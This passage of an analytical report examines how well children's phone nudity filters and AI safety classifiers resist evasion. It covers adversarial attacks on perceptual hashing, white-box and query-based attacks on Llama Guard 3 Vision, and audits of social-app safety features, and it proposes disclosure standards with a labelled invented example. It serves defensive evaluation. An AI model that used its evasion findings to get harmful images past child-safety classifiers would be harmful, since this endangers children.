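The operator of an online service can estimate its filter's miss rate by having trained staff review a random sample of the pictures the filter passed. The maker of a private phone filter can't do this because it never receives the pictures. Complaints are a poor substitute because people complain when a filter blocks harmless pictures, but a child who has found a way past it is unlikely to report it. If the maker relies on complaints to adjust the threshold, it may keep making the filter more lenient without noticing that the filter misses more.

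Privacy also rules out one remedy that Alecci and colleagues recommend, passing uncertain or high-risk cases to a human reviewer. Sending a child's private pictures to strangers would defeat the purpose of checking them on the phone. A phone could run a second classifier on uncertain cases instead, but an attacker could study that one too.

A university or regulator can buy the same phone that families buy and test its filter at length without the maker's permission. A maker that publishes its failure rates can therefore expect others to check them.

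### Matching known pictures

An earlier debate about checking pictures on phones concerned matching. In matching, software calculates a short signature for each picture, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with the signatures of known illegal images. Similar pictures have similar signatures, so a resized copy should still match.

Suppose a signature has 64 ones and zeros, and the software allows up to six differences. A resized copy whose signature differs from the original's in three places is a match. If someone alters the picture until its signature differs in seven places, the software doesn't detect it.

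A matching system can identify a known image without being able to detect nudity or violence in general, but it can't recognise a new one. A nude picture that a teenager has just taken won't be in any database, so a filter meant to block it at the camera needs a classifier. A classifier can assess new pictures, though it may confuse harmful ones with harmless ones that look similar.

To evade a classifier, an attacker has to make a picture score like a harmless one, whereas to evade a matching system, the attacker only has to make it differ enough from one particular original. The defender can then add the altered copy to the matching system's database, but this works only if the attacker produces the same alteration again.

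In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye of Imperial College London tested five matching methods, including PDQ, which Facebook developed. They used ordinary photographs from ImageNet in place of illegal ones and left out pictures with faces. In each of ten rounds, they built a database of 100,000 pictures and tried to disguise 1,000 of them. Their software could calculate signatures but had no information about how each method worked.

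The attack succeeded on all 10,000 pictures against four of the methods, and on all but one picture against the fifth. It could also alter the same picture in many different ways, so adding altered copies to the database would probably not have stopped it.

Allowing more differences between signatures makes evasion harder but causes more false matches. The researchers estimated that if WhatsApp had scanned the 4.5 billion images its users shared each day in 2017, the methods would have wrongly flagged between 5 million and 44 million a day at their strictest settings. One method, pHash, would have wrongly flagged about 3.3 billion a day at its loosest setting, and the attack still succeeded on every picture.

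These estimates depend on the size of the database, because the system compares every new picture with every entry, and each comparison could produce a false match. A classifier doesn't compare pictures with a database, so its wrongful-block rate doesn't grow with database size.

Jain and colleagues also worked out the smallest change that evades a simplified kind of matching. Several methods shrink a picture, turn it grey and apply a calculation that can shorten a change but never lengthen it. An attacker therefore has to change the small grey picture by at least T to move the signature by a distance T. A change of exactly T is enough if the calculation doesn't shorten it and every pixel stays within the allowed range. The smallest successful attack is then the same size as the matching threshold, which is a far more exact answer than anyone has for a large neural network.

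It is less certain how visible the changes were. At the loosest PDQ setting, a typical change of about 25 levels out of 255 per pixel was enough for 73.3% of pictures. The researchers call changes of this size imperceptible, but they measured similarity with software. These changes are several times larger than those in most of the gradient attacks on nudity classifiers, and some viewers might notice them even if the content stayed clear.

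The success rate of over 99.9% applies to matching and can't be used to predict how often someone could evade a nudity classifier. Jain and colleagues' assumption about the attacker's access is more relevant. They let the attacker calculate as many signatures as needed because most proposed systems would calculate them on the phone. They note that a version of the iPhone's software already contained the model from Apple's matching proposal, and that Apple called this "expected behavior".

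### An audit of advertised safety features

Even a robust classifier gives little protection if the feature built around it doesn't work. In June 2026, researchers at the Cybersafety Research Center, run jointly by New York University and Northeastern University, published an audit of 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to their own summary, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, they checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Only 35 features passed both checks.

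The tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The researchers set up accounts with children's birthdates and others for adults aged 25 or over. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* describes the three situations they acted out: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get round a feature, and an adult trying to get past the protections on a teenager's account. The people in these situations resemble several of the attackers that a phone filter's threat model has to include.

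Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the reasons for the 51 failures. Nine features were "missing", meaning the researchers couldn't trigger them even by following the company's instructions. Another 34 were "broken" because they didn't work or were trivial to get round, and 12 of these were also hard to find. The remaining eight worked but were "buried" under layers of settings or too difficult for an average child to set up.

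The headline figure of 59% therefore combines features that didn't work, which made up half of the 86, with eight that were only hard to find. A parent setting up a child's phone might still find those eight, but can't fix the ones that didn't work.

Duffy gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. These rates don't show which platform is safest, and the researchers don't claim they do, as Horváth (2026) points out in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*. The audit covered 29 features on Instagram but only 11 on Snapchat, and counted each one equally, whether it blocked messages from strangers or suggested a break.

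An earlier test gave a similar result for Instagram. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* (2025) reports that 64% of the safety tools tested were ineffective and 17% worked as described. Academics from the same two universities took part, so the two tests are only partly independent.

Many features relied on lists of blocked words, which a simple misspelling could evade. When a user typed the start of "eating disorder", Instagram suggested searches with deliberate misspellings, so a child didn't have to think of one. Other failures did not involve classifiers. On Snapchat, for example, an adult account could find and message a child's account.

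The companies dispute much of this. Snapchat's spokesperson objected that many findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass protections, which typical users don't make. That objection is fair regarding how often failures happen in daily use, but it doesn't address whether a determined teenager or adult could cause one. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that some "missing" features had no reason to appear. For example, the researchers had posted bullying comments between teen accounts, and Instagram said its prompt to reconsider isn't meant to appear when the two users follow each other.

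Part of the disagreement is about what a feature is supposed to do. Instagram stopped adults from starting conversations with children who didn't follow them, but an adult could reply if the child wrote first. The researchers thought this weakened the protection, while Meta said the feature was working as intended. Engadget later removed a reference to an Instagram contact feature from its article because the researchers had found that the feature worked as intended. A disclosure can avoid some of these arguments if failure is defined before the tests begin.

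The definition of failure would matter a great deal for phone filters. The researchers counted YouTube's redirection to support resources as a failure because a child could click away from it and carry on. By the same standard, a nudity warning that a teenager can tap through would probably fail, even if the classifier recognised the picture correctly.

The audit has other limits as evidence about phone filters. It tested features inside online services, left out parental controls, and gave each feature a pass or fail instead of a failure rate. Heat Initiative, a nonprofit, supported the work and co-published it with the centre.

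The New York Times reproduced many of the researchers' findings, according to its article, reprinted in The Star as *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026). The Times got the same Snapchat results nearly a month after the researchers had reported them to the company. TikTok had meanwhile removed the harmful search suggestions, but a test account still received a stream of posts promoting extreme weight loss after a few searches about dieting. TikTok could change its suggestions without waiting for users to update a model on their phones.

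The features that passed often removed a risk instead of trying to detect it. TikTok's version for under-13s has no search or messaging, so there are no search terms to misspell and no messages to filter. Instagram makes new teen accounts private by default, which protects children who never open the settings.

The researchers also read hundreds of company statements about the features. Lexie Matsumoto, one of the report's authors, told the New York Times that the statements included phrases such as "We make it difficult" without describing the measures behind them.

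## What makers publish about their filters today

Apple, Google and HMD publish neither a miss rate nor a wrongful-block rate for the filters on their phones. SafeToNet publishes both for HarmBlock but gives no results from its evasion tests. Meta has published an evasion test with a threat model and failure rates, but the classifier it tested screens conversations with AI assistants, not a child's photos.

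### The documents side by side

Phone makers describe their filters mainly on support pages for families and in guides for app developers. HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?* is one of the shortest, at four sentences. Companies that release classifiers for anyone to download usually attach a model card, a short document about how they trained and tested the model and where it may fail. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* covers ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is the longer technical report. Meta has released two comparable models. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and Meta's model card *Llama Guard 4 12B* covers its 2025 successor.

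The open models have between 4 and 12 billion weights. Even the smallest would take up about 2 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight. That is at least 50 times the size of HarmBlock's model, which SafeToNet says is under 40 megabytes. The open models' error rates don't apply to phone filters, but the documents published with these models show how much a maker can disclose.

In the table, "none" means the maker gives no such information about that filter in its support pages, developer guides, model card or technical report.

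| Filter | Miss rate | Wrongful-block rate | Test data | Evasion test | Version tested | Tester | Route for reporting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Communication Safety | None | None | None | None | None | None | For reporting senders, not filter errors |
| Google, Sensitive Content Warnings | None, but admits misses | None, but admits wrongful blocks | None | None | None | None | General page feedback |
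| HMD, HarmBlock on the Fuse | None | None | "Mobile user testing", no details | None | None | SafeToNet | General page feedback |
| SafeToNet, HarmBlock | 7.2% | 0.54% | In-house set, size not given | Done, no results given | "Current" model, no number | SafeToNet; separate evaluation with the Internet Watch Foundation | Vulnerability form |
| Google, ShieldGemma 2 | 10.3% sexual, 9.6% violent | Not stated, but readers can work it out | About 500 generated images per category | None | Named | Google | Contact address |
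| Chi and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 Vision | 38% of user messages, 8% of replies | 5.2% and 1.6% | In-house set | Two attacks, with results | Named | Meta | Contact address |
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | 59% with one image | 9% with one image | In-house set | None | Named | Meta | Invitation to report, no terms |

### Apple and Google

Apple tells parents that its filter looks for pictures that "might contain" nudity, gore or violence, but doesn't say how often it is wrong. Apple's page on the adult version of the feature gives no error rates either. Google at least tells users that its feature "isn't perfect" and that it can both miss harmful images and flag harmless ones.

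Google's pages also differ on what the filter checks. The general page describes warnings for images and videos, while the page for parents of supervised children describes a feature that "works on images". A parent who reads both can't tell whether the filter checks videos. Google also links to transparency logs, which are public records for checking its claims about the SafetyCore software package. These logs can help outsiders establish which software a phone is running, but they don't show how many nude pictures that software misses.

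With iOS 27, Apple's warning lets a child report the sender of a nude picture, and the picture then goes to Apple for review. The option appears only after the filter detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call. If an altered picture gets past the filter, the child sees neither the warning nor the option to report, so Apple could receive many reports without learning of any evasions.

Apple's *Sensitive Content Analysis* describes a special QR code and a settings profile that let developers trigger their app's response to sensitive content without handling explicit pictures. These tools test whether the app reacts properly once Apple's software has flagged something, but they don't test the classifier itself.

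A researcher with a paid developer account could run Apple's classifier on real test pictures and count the verdicts. However, Apple forbids developers to send verdicts off the device, and its guide mentions no exception for test pictures, so the researcher would need to ask Apple whether publishing a miss rate would break this rule.

### What "up to 95%" leaves open

HMD says on its accuracy page that HarmBlock achieved "weighted average accuracy of up to 95%" in identifying explicit and neutral content. Suppose the test used 1,000 explicit pictures and 9,000 neutral ones. A filter that was right about 95% of all 10,000 would make 500 mistakes. One filter could make them all by missing half the explicit pictures, and another by wrongly identifying 500 neutral pictures as explicit.

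| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures missed | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |
| Neutral pictures blocked | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) |
| Accuracy over all pictures | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy if both categories count equally | 95% | 77% |

Filter B lets through nine times as many explicit pictures as filter A. Filter A wrongly blocks one neutral picture in 20, which would make a phone tiresome to use. A parent can't tell from the 95% figure which filter their child has.

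HMD does not explain what it means by "weighted", and the answer might rule out filter B. If each category counts equally, as in the table's last row, filter B scores below 95%. A score of 95% would then mean that the miss rate and the wrongful-block rate add up to 10%, so the filter could miss at most one explicit picture in ten. If each category counts in proportion to its size, the score is ordinary accuracy, and both filters reach 95%. HMD might also have averaged over something else, such as different phones or parts of the product.

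"Up to" weakens the claim further, because it suggests that 95% was the best of several results. HMD doesn't give the other results or the number of pictures. It also doesn't date the page or identify the version of the filter.

### SafeToNet's own figures

SafeToNet's July 2026 engineering account is much more informative. Its accuracy of 97.78%, miss rate of 7.22% and wrongful-block rate of 0.54% are enough to work out the mix of pictures in the test. If p is the share that was explicit, then

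0.9278p + 0.9946(1 − p) = 0.9778

which makes p about 0.25. SafeToNet's F1 score of 95.45% fits the same mix.

A quarter of the test pictures were explicit, a far higher share than most children's phones would ever display. In the test, fewer than 2% of the pictures the filter flagged were harmless. If only one picture in 1,000 on a phone were explicit, then among 10,000 pictures the filter would catch about nine of the ten explicit ones and wrongly flag about 54 harmless ones, so roughly six out of seven alarms would be false. HarmBlock confirms a result over repeated frames, which may reduce false alarms in use, but SafeToNet gives no figure for the complete product.

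The rates also depend on what counts as explicit. HMD's *What type of content does HarmBlock AI detect and block?* says the filter detects images and videos that contain nudity. SafeToNet's *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* says it may also block images of people in underwear or swimwear, because the company would rather be "slightly over-cautious". Blocking a beach photo is therefore an error by HMD's definition, but SafeToNet accepts it as a deliberate trade-off. To interpret the 0.54% figure, readers need to know how SafeToNet labelled such photos in its test, which the company doesn't say.

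The evaluation with the Internet Watch Foundation is the only test in these documents that involved an outside body. The model flagged the whole sample at its most protective setting, and further processing classified about 80% of it specifically as child sexual abuse material. SafeToNet says it observed no increase in false alarms on neutral pictures with this approach, but it doesn't give the size of either set. Flagging every picture in a random sample of 300 would support a miss rate below about 1%, whereas a sample of 30 would only support a rate below about 10%.

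SafeToNet describes its evasion testing as part of refining the model. That is a sensible way to build a filter, but a poor source of figures for a disclosure, because the company trained the model on several of the kinds of change it then used to look for weaknesses. Published results should come from a finished version and include changes that its developers kept out of training. The company also compared error rates by age, gender and skin tone, but it published neither those results nor the results of its evasion testing.

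It is unclear whether the benchmark applies to the phones families have bought. SafeToNet attributes the figures to its "current mobile-ready baseline", but neither company states which version the HMD Fuse runs.

### Claims that sound like robustness

HMD says that users cannot uninstall HarmBlock or bypass it with a VPN, which is a claim about circumvention. On its accuracy page, as it stood in September 2026, SafeToNet addresses ordinary error, acknowledging that the filter sometimes blocks safe content and sometimes misses harmful content. Neither statement shows how often an altered picture gets past the filter.

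The VPN claim is narrower than a parent may think. A VPN reroutes internet traffic, which can defeat a filter that blocks websites by address but shouldn't affect a classifier that scores what is on the screen. HMD also forbids third-party VPNs while HarmBlock's website blocking is on. Google makes a similar claim about circumvention, telling parents that a supervised child cannot uninstall SafetyCore.

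SafeToNet wants independent assessors to examine all filters of this kind, including its own. Its *Other Frequently Asked Questions* lists what assessors should consider, including technical accuracy, bias, battery use and whether the filter is "non-circumventable". Evasion isn't on the list by name, so an assessor who followed it literally could approve a filter that children can't switch off but that misses every picture with inverted colours.

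### What the open classifiers' makers publish

Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision includes several parts of a robustness disclosure. The classifier can check either what a user sends to an AI assistant or what the assistant replies. Chi and colleagues state their threat model, an attacker who has the full model (which Meta releases publicly) and wants harmful content to pass as safe. They used two established white-box attacks, one on 100 harmful conversations that included a picture and the other on 100 with text only.

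| What the classifier checked | What the attacker altered | Passed as safe, no attack | Passed as safe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message with a picture | Picture, up to 8 levels per value | 21% | 70% |
| User's message with a picture | Picture, without limit | 21% | 82% |
| Reply in a conversation with a picture | Picture, up to 8 levels per value | 6% | 22% |
| Reply in a conversation with a picture | Picture, without limit | 6% | 27% |
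| User's message, text only | User's message | 4% | 72% |
| Reply, text only | User's message | 16% | 30% |
| Reply, text only | Reply | 16% | 75% |

The last column gives miss rates under attack. In the first row, the classifier caught 79 of the 100 messages before the attack and 30 afterwards. If the 21 messages it originally missed still got through, the attack succeeded on 49 of the 79 it had caught, a success rate of 62%. With only 100 conversations, the true miss rate under attack for similar messages could be between about 60% and 79%. These conversations may also have been easier than usual, since the classifier missed 21% of them before the attack, compared with 38% of harmful user messages in Meta's full test set.

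Attacks were much less effective when the classifier checked the reply and the attacker could alter only the user's message or picture. Chi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check both sides of a conversation. A phone filter can't do this with a picture that a stranger sends, because it has only the altered picture to check.

Chi and colleagues consider their results a "reasonable upper-bound" on the model's weaknesses in practice, because real attackers would usually know less than the simulated ones. That may hold for the two attacks they ran, but not for better ones. They also didn't test simple edits a teenager could make, such as crops or colour changes. They claim far less about robustness in general than HMD and SafeToNet do, writing that complete robustness "is considered impossible as of today".

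Meta published less about evasion on the card for the next model, Llama Guard 4. Meta warns that the model "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks" but gives no rates for them. It does give ordinary error rates and, unlike HMD, explains how it averages them. In the English and image tests, each of 13 categories of harm counts equally.

The card also shows how much an in-house result depends on the test set. With a single image, Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of harmful replies, which Meta lists as 10 points better than Llama Guard 3 Vision, so the older model must have caught about 31%. In 2024, Chi and colleagues reported that the older model caught 92% on a different in-house set. Equal weighting of the categories can't explain most of that gap, because the older model had scored reasonably well in all of them. SafeToNet's 92.78% detection rate also comes from a set that outsiders can't examine.

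Readers can calculate ShieldGemma 2's wrongful-block rates from figures Google published, though Google did not state the rates directly. For sexual content, the model caught 89.7% of the harmful pictures, and 87.6% of the pictures it flagged were harmful. The test used about 500 pictures, of which 39%, or about 195, were harmful. The model therefore caught about 175 of these and wrongly flagged about 25 of the other 305, a wrongful-block rate of roughly 8%. The same calculation gives about 10% for violence.

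The technical report describes some of the training data as "adversarial". These are borderline pictures that Google's researchers generated from descriptions an earlier ShieldGemma model had wrongly flagged or wrongly passed. Training the new model on them raised the F1 score for violence from 0.823 to 0.850 and left the score for sexual content unchanged. The researchers did not test whether altering a harmful picture would get it past the filter.

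Google's researchers also tested the model on pictures from UnsafeBench, which they relabelled to fit Google's own definitions. The F1 score for sexual content was 0.642, compared with 0.886 on Google's generated pictures. Some of the drop may come from a smaller share of harmful pictures, which tends to lower F1 even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. The researchers also warn that the model isn't designed to judge harm that arises from a picture combined with the text laid over it. None of the phone makers' documents is as specific about what its classifier can't do.

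### Reporting a way past HarmBlock

SafeToNet's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers the model itself and "any way of evading, degrading or switching off" its protection if "the cause is in our code". It also covers leaks of images or data and flaws in SafeToNet's own websites and apps.

A picture that fools the classifier should therefore qualify, but other cases are less clear. If a picture gets through because it appears between two checks of the screen, the cause may be a setting the phone's manufacturer chose. The policy makes manufacturers responsible for how they build HarmBlock into their products. SafeToNet asks researchers to send it doubtful cases anyway, and promises to find the right company, pass the report on with the researcher's permission and stay involved.

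SafeToNet aims to acknowledge reports within five business days and to fix confirmed problems within "an appropriate timeframe", which it doesn't define. It says it will not "unreasonably seek to prevent" researchers from publishing after reasonable coordination. It also promises to tell people who are at real risk, and not to use the waiting period before publication to keep parents uninformed.

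Legal protection for researchers is vaguer. Under the heading "You will not be punished for helping", SafeToNet promises only to respond and be helpful, and does not explicitly commit not to sue. It also says it cannot speak for manufacturers, so anyone who tests HarmBlock on an HMD phone would have to check HMD's policy too.

Some of SafeToNet's rules suit researchers who find a leak better than those who measure evasion. For example, researchers must "look at only as much as you need to prove the point". One altered picture can prove that evasion is possible, but estimating how often it works takes hundreds. The rule is probably meant to protect private data, and SafeToNet could state that it welcomes large tests on a researcher's own phone.

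SafeToNet also requires researchers to describe their findings without sending real images of a person. This is a sound precaution for a nudity filter, but an attack that depends on exact pixel values may be impossible to reproduce from a description. SafeToNet offers to work out a safe way to share images that are legal.

Parents report mistakes through the same form as security researchers. The form could therefore collect reports of ordinary misses, wrongful blocks and deliberate evasions together, and SafeToNet doesn't commit to publishing how many of each it receives.

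### The reasons makers give

Privacy is the clearest reason phone makers give for collecting so little information. Apple tells developers that its framework is not meant "as a way for an app to report on someone's behavior", and Google says that classification results stay on the device. Privacy prevents makers from reporting miss rates from daily use, but they can still publish laboratory results. A maker can test its filter on pictures gathered lawfully for the purpose, as Google did for ShieldGemma 2.

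SafeToNet says it hides the model's confidence scores because they could help an attacker "reverse-engineer the decision boundary". That reason doesn't apply to failure rates over a whole test set, which don't reveal the score of any individual picture. They do, however, give an attacker some idea of which kinds of change to a picture are worth trying.

The law also limits what makers can test. SafeToNet's engineers can't lawfully possess child sexual abuse material, so they took the model to the Internet Watch Foundation and received the results without the pictures. This restriction doesn't prevent evasion tests on lawful images of adults.

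Meta says it leaves out comparisons with competitors because other companies' models follow different definitions of harm. Miss rates for "nudity" from Apple, Google and SafeToNet would be hard to compare for the same reason, but each company could still publish its rate alongside its definition.

Apple, Google and HMD give no reason in these documents for withholding error rates or evasion results. Meta risked less by publishing its own than a maker with a private model would by releasing the same detail, because anyone could already download Meta's model and attack it.

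## What a disclosure should contain, with a worked example

Apple, Google, HMD and SafeToNet publish no evasion results for their phone filters, so their documents can't serve as a template for a robustness disclosure. Two established formats supply much of what such a disclosure needs: model cards, which describe how an AI model performs, and the rules for testing whether a face or fingerprint lock accepts fakes. The twelve fields and three levels of publication proposed below build on those formats, and the worked example uses an invented filter.

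### What model cards and biometric tests already cover

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for developers to publish with a trained model. Its nine sections cover the model, its intended use, the factors that affect its performance, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. In it, developers state which version they tested, how it differs from earlier ones and which threshold they used. They also break down error rates by groups of people and give margins of error where they can.

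A disclosure should state which version of the filter was tested, because results can differ between versions. In a sample card for Perspective, the comment-scoring service, the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth handled them more evenly.

A model card has no section for deliberate attacks. Mitchell and colleagues list adversarial testing as a separate tool, and they admit that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writers. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects.

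Biometric testing starts with the ways an attacker might try to fool the system, such as holding up a printed photo, wearing a mask or moulding a copy of a fingerprint. Under the standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), testers group the fakes into "species" by how they are made and report a separate error rate for each. The standard also defines the error rate of the most successful species for an attacker with a given level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

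ISO illustrates the reason with two systems tested against ten species of fake. The first detects every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of each. The first has the higher average but is less secure, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time.

Phone makers already work under limits of this kind. For the strongest class of lock, Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* lets fakes succeed at most 7% of the time overall, and any single type of fake at most 40%. Google (2018) had explained that such measures are needed because error rates for randomly chosen inputs don't account for an active attacker.

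Most of this carries over to content filters. For example, turning pictures into negatives is one species of attack. Android also doesn't count tests that used an invalid fake, meaning one that couldn't unlock the phone even with fake detection switched off. The equivalent of an invalid fake for a filter is a picture altered so that nobody can recognise nudity in it.

However, ISO's biometric standard doesn't cover the security of the whole system, so a filter that never checks the web browser could do well in a similar test. ISO also warns that different laboratories may not reproduce each other's error rates. Adopting the standard's format would make filter disclosures easier to read, but it wouldn't make different makers' figures comparable.

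### Twelve fields and the failures they prevent

| Field | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | Families rely on results for a model their phone doesn't run | Model cards |
| Apps and functions covered | Parents assume the filter checks apps that it ignores | Proposal, adapted from "intended use" in model cards |
| Definition of harmful content | Two makers count the same beach photo differently | Proposal |
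| Threshold | A maker tests a strict setting and sells a lenient one | Model cards |
| Test data and groups left out | A good overall result hides a poor one for some people or pictures | Model cards |
| Threat models | Readers take a test of casual attempts as evidence against skilled attackers | Biometric testing |
| Attack families and effort | A tester gets a low rate by giving up early | Biometric testing; limits on tries are a proposal |
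| Results by attack and type of harm, with uncertainty | An average hides an attack that nearly always works | Biometric testing; the split by harm is a proposal |
| Wrongful blocks | A filter looks robust because it blocks almost everything | Both formats |
| Tester and funding | Readers mistake a maker's own test for an independent one | Biometric testing; funding is a proposal |
| Known weaknesses | Users discover a flaw only after somebody exploits it | Model cards |
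| Date and retest triggers | A result stays in circulation after the filter or the attacks have changed | Biometric testing, adapted |

The version field should name the phone as well as the filter model. ISO warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier biometric measurements useless, and Android's guidance is to test on the actual device where possible. A filter's results can also change if a new phone resizes pictures differently or checks the screen less often.

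A fixed wrongful-block rate makes thresholds easier to compare. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms for detecting fake or disguised faces, using about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine images. Among other things, they measured the share of attacks each algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images. Filter makers could report their miss rates at the same 1%, alongside the results at the threshold they use.

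Miss rates in the NIST results also varied widely by attack. When people were trying to avoid recognition, the best algorithms missed none of the protective face masks but 62% of another type of attack. Even within one type, printed photos and screens, the lowest miss rate was 0.9% when the edges were visible and 6% when the picture was zoomed in to hide them. A disclosure that reports only "resistance to edited images" could therefore conceal large differences between edits.

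The same applies to types of harm. Qu and colleagues found that image classifiers had average F1 scores close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations of groups, such as older women, because a model can do well for women and for older people separately but badly for older women. But each split leaves fewer pictures per group. If a tester has 200 pictures of one group and an attack succeeds on 20% of them, the 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 26%. A maker that wants to report on many groups needs a larger test set and should name any groups that have too few pictures.

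The tester's skill also affects the result. ISO notes that a different tester may get a higher or lower error rate with the same type of fake. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, requires vendors to use third-party laboratories that it has accredited (*FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, 2025). A filter disclosure should state which laboratory ran the test, who paid it and whether the filter's maker could have stopped publication.

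A filter disclosure should commit the maker to a new test when a significant new attack appears, even if the filter hasn't changed, because attackers learn new methods. The FIDO Alliance likewise reviews its requirements periodically, and in 2023 it added deepfake videos to the attacks that laboratories test.

### The record for an invented filter

Everything in the following record is fictional. It describes a nudity filter at the level of detail a real maker could publish.

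| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and model version | Example Filter 4.1 on the Example Phone 2 |
| Apps and functions covered | Camera, photo gallery and the phone's own messaging app. Doesn't check other apps or the web |
| Definition of harmful content | Nudity and sexual acts in photographs, AI-generated pictures and drawings. Swimwear counts as harmless |
| Threshold | 0.80, as on phones sold in shops |
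| Test data and groups left out | 2,000 explicit pictures of adults and 10,000 harmless pictures, none of them used in training. No video and no explicit pictures of children |
| Threat models | A curious child; a peer or groomer with the same phone; a toolmaker with a copy of the model |
| Attack families and effort | Four families, with the limits shown in the next table |
| Results | Unaltered, the filter missed 80 of 2,000 explicit pictures (4%). For altered pictures, see the next table |
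| Wrongful blocks | 100 of 10,000 harmless pictures (1%) |
| Tester and funding | A university laboratory. The maker paid for the test but had no veto over publication |
| Known weaknesses | Drawings; one simple edit that the maker has not yet fixed |
| Date and retest triggers | November 2026. Retest after any change to the model, threshold or image processing, after a significant new attack, and within 12 months |

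The filter caught 1,920 of the explicit pictures, and the testers then altered those. They counted an attempt as successful only if a person could still recognise the nudity.

| Alteration | Effort allowed per picture | Pictures that passed | Attack success rate (95% interval) | Miss rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling | One routine change, such as recompression | 58 | 3% (2–4%) | 6.9% |
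| Simple deliberate edits | Up to 10 edits | 384 | 20% (18–22%) | 23.2% |
| Query-based attack | Up to 1,000 tries with yes-or-no verdicts | 960 | 50% (48–52%) | 52% |
| White-box attack | Full copy of the model | 1,900 | 99% (98–99%) | 99% |

Ordinary handling is the baseline for the other rows. Each miss rate under attack includes the 80 pictures the filter missed from the start, so the rate for simple edits is (80 + 384) / 2,000 = 23.2%.

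The interval for simple edits comes from the usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. With a success rate of 0.20 and 1,920 pictures, the standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,920) ≈ 0.009

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 1.8 percentage points, either side of the estimate, so it runs from 18.2% to 21.8%. For rates close to 0% or 100%, testers need a formula that allows a lopsided interval.

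This calculation treats the pictures as independent. Suppose instead that ten pictures came from each photo shoot, and that pictures from the same shoot tended to pass or fail together, with a correlation of 0.3. The variance would then be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 17–23%. Testers should therefore report how many separate sources their pictures came from. Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in which pictures they drew, not for the tester's skill. A more skilled tester with the same ten edits per picture might succeed 35% of the time.

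Large samples are also faster to test on filters than on locks. Android calculates that a margin of 5 percentage points takes 385 attempts per person. For ten people, that is 3,850 attempts, or about 32 hours at 30 seconds each. A phone that checked 20 pictures a second could do the same number in just over three minutes. Preparing the alterations and checking them by eye would take longer, but a maker would have little excuse for testing only 50 pictures.

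The record should also break down the results by type of picture. For simple edits, the invented figures are:

| Type of explicit picture | Number tested | Missed unaltered | Passed after simple edits | Miss rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,200 | 24 | 176 | 16.7% |
| AI-generated pictures | 500 | 26 | 118 | 28.8% |
| Drawings | 300 | 30 | 90 | 40% |

The overall rate of 23.2% is too pessimistic for photographs and much too optimistic for drawings. It also depends on how many drawings the testers chose to include.

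Wrongful blocks need a similar breakdown. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless pictures showed beaches or sports, and the filter wrongly blocked 60 of them, or 6%, along with 40 of the other 9,000, or 0.4%. A family that takes mostly beach pictures would then see wrongful blocks much more often than the overall rate of 1% suggests.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

A maker could average the four miss rates in the record and report that "45% of altered pictures get through", but that figure would not match the miss rate for any attacker in the threat model. It is almost double the rate for a child who tries simple edits and less than half the rate for someone with a copy of the model.

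The maker could also lower the average miss rate without improving the filter. If the testers added four more kinds of ordinary handling, each with a miss rate of 6.9%, the average over eight tests would fall from 45% to 26%. Weighting each attack by how often people use it would be more sensible, but makers of private filters don't have that information.

Reporting only the first row would mislead more. The maker could truthfully say that its filter "still catches 97% of the explicit pictures it recognises after routine changes". Parents might think this figure measures resistance to evasion, but simple edits get more than three times as many explicit pictures past the filter as ordinary handling does.

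The last row would mislead in the other direction if it appeared alone. A 99% miss rate makes the filter look useless, although it catches 96% of unaltered explicit pictures. The white-box figure matters mainly as a warning about ready-made evasion tools. If one became available, the maker would have to move that figure into the child's row of the threat model.

The shortest fair summary would therefore include the miss rate for unaltered pictures (4% for the invented filter), the wrongful-block rate (1%), and the worst miss rate for each kind of attacker: 23.2% for a child using simple edits, 52% for someone who makes up to 1,000 tries on the same phone, and 99% for a toolmaker who has the model.

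### Whether to keep the results secret

Publishing failure rates could help people who want to cause failures. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps attackers who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. If a method is very easy to apply, that group includes people with hardly any skill.

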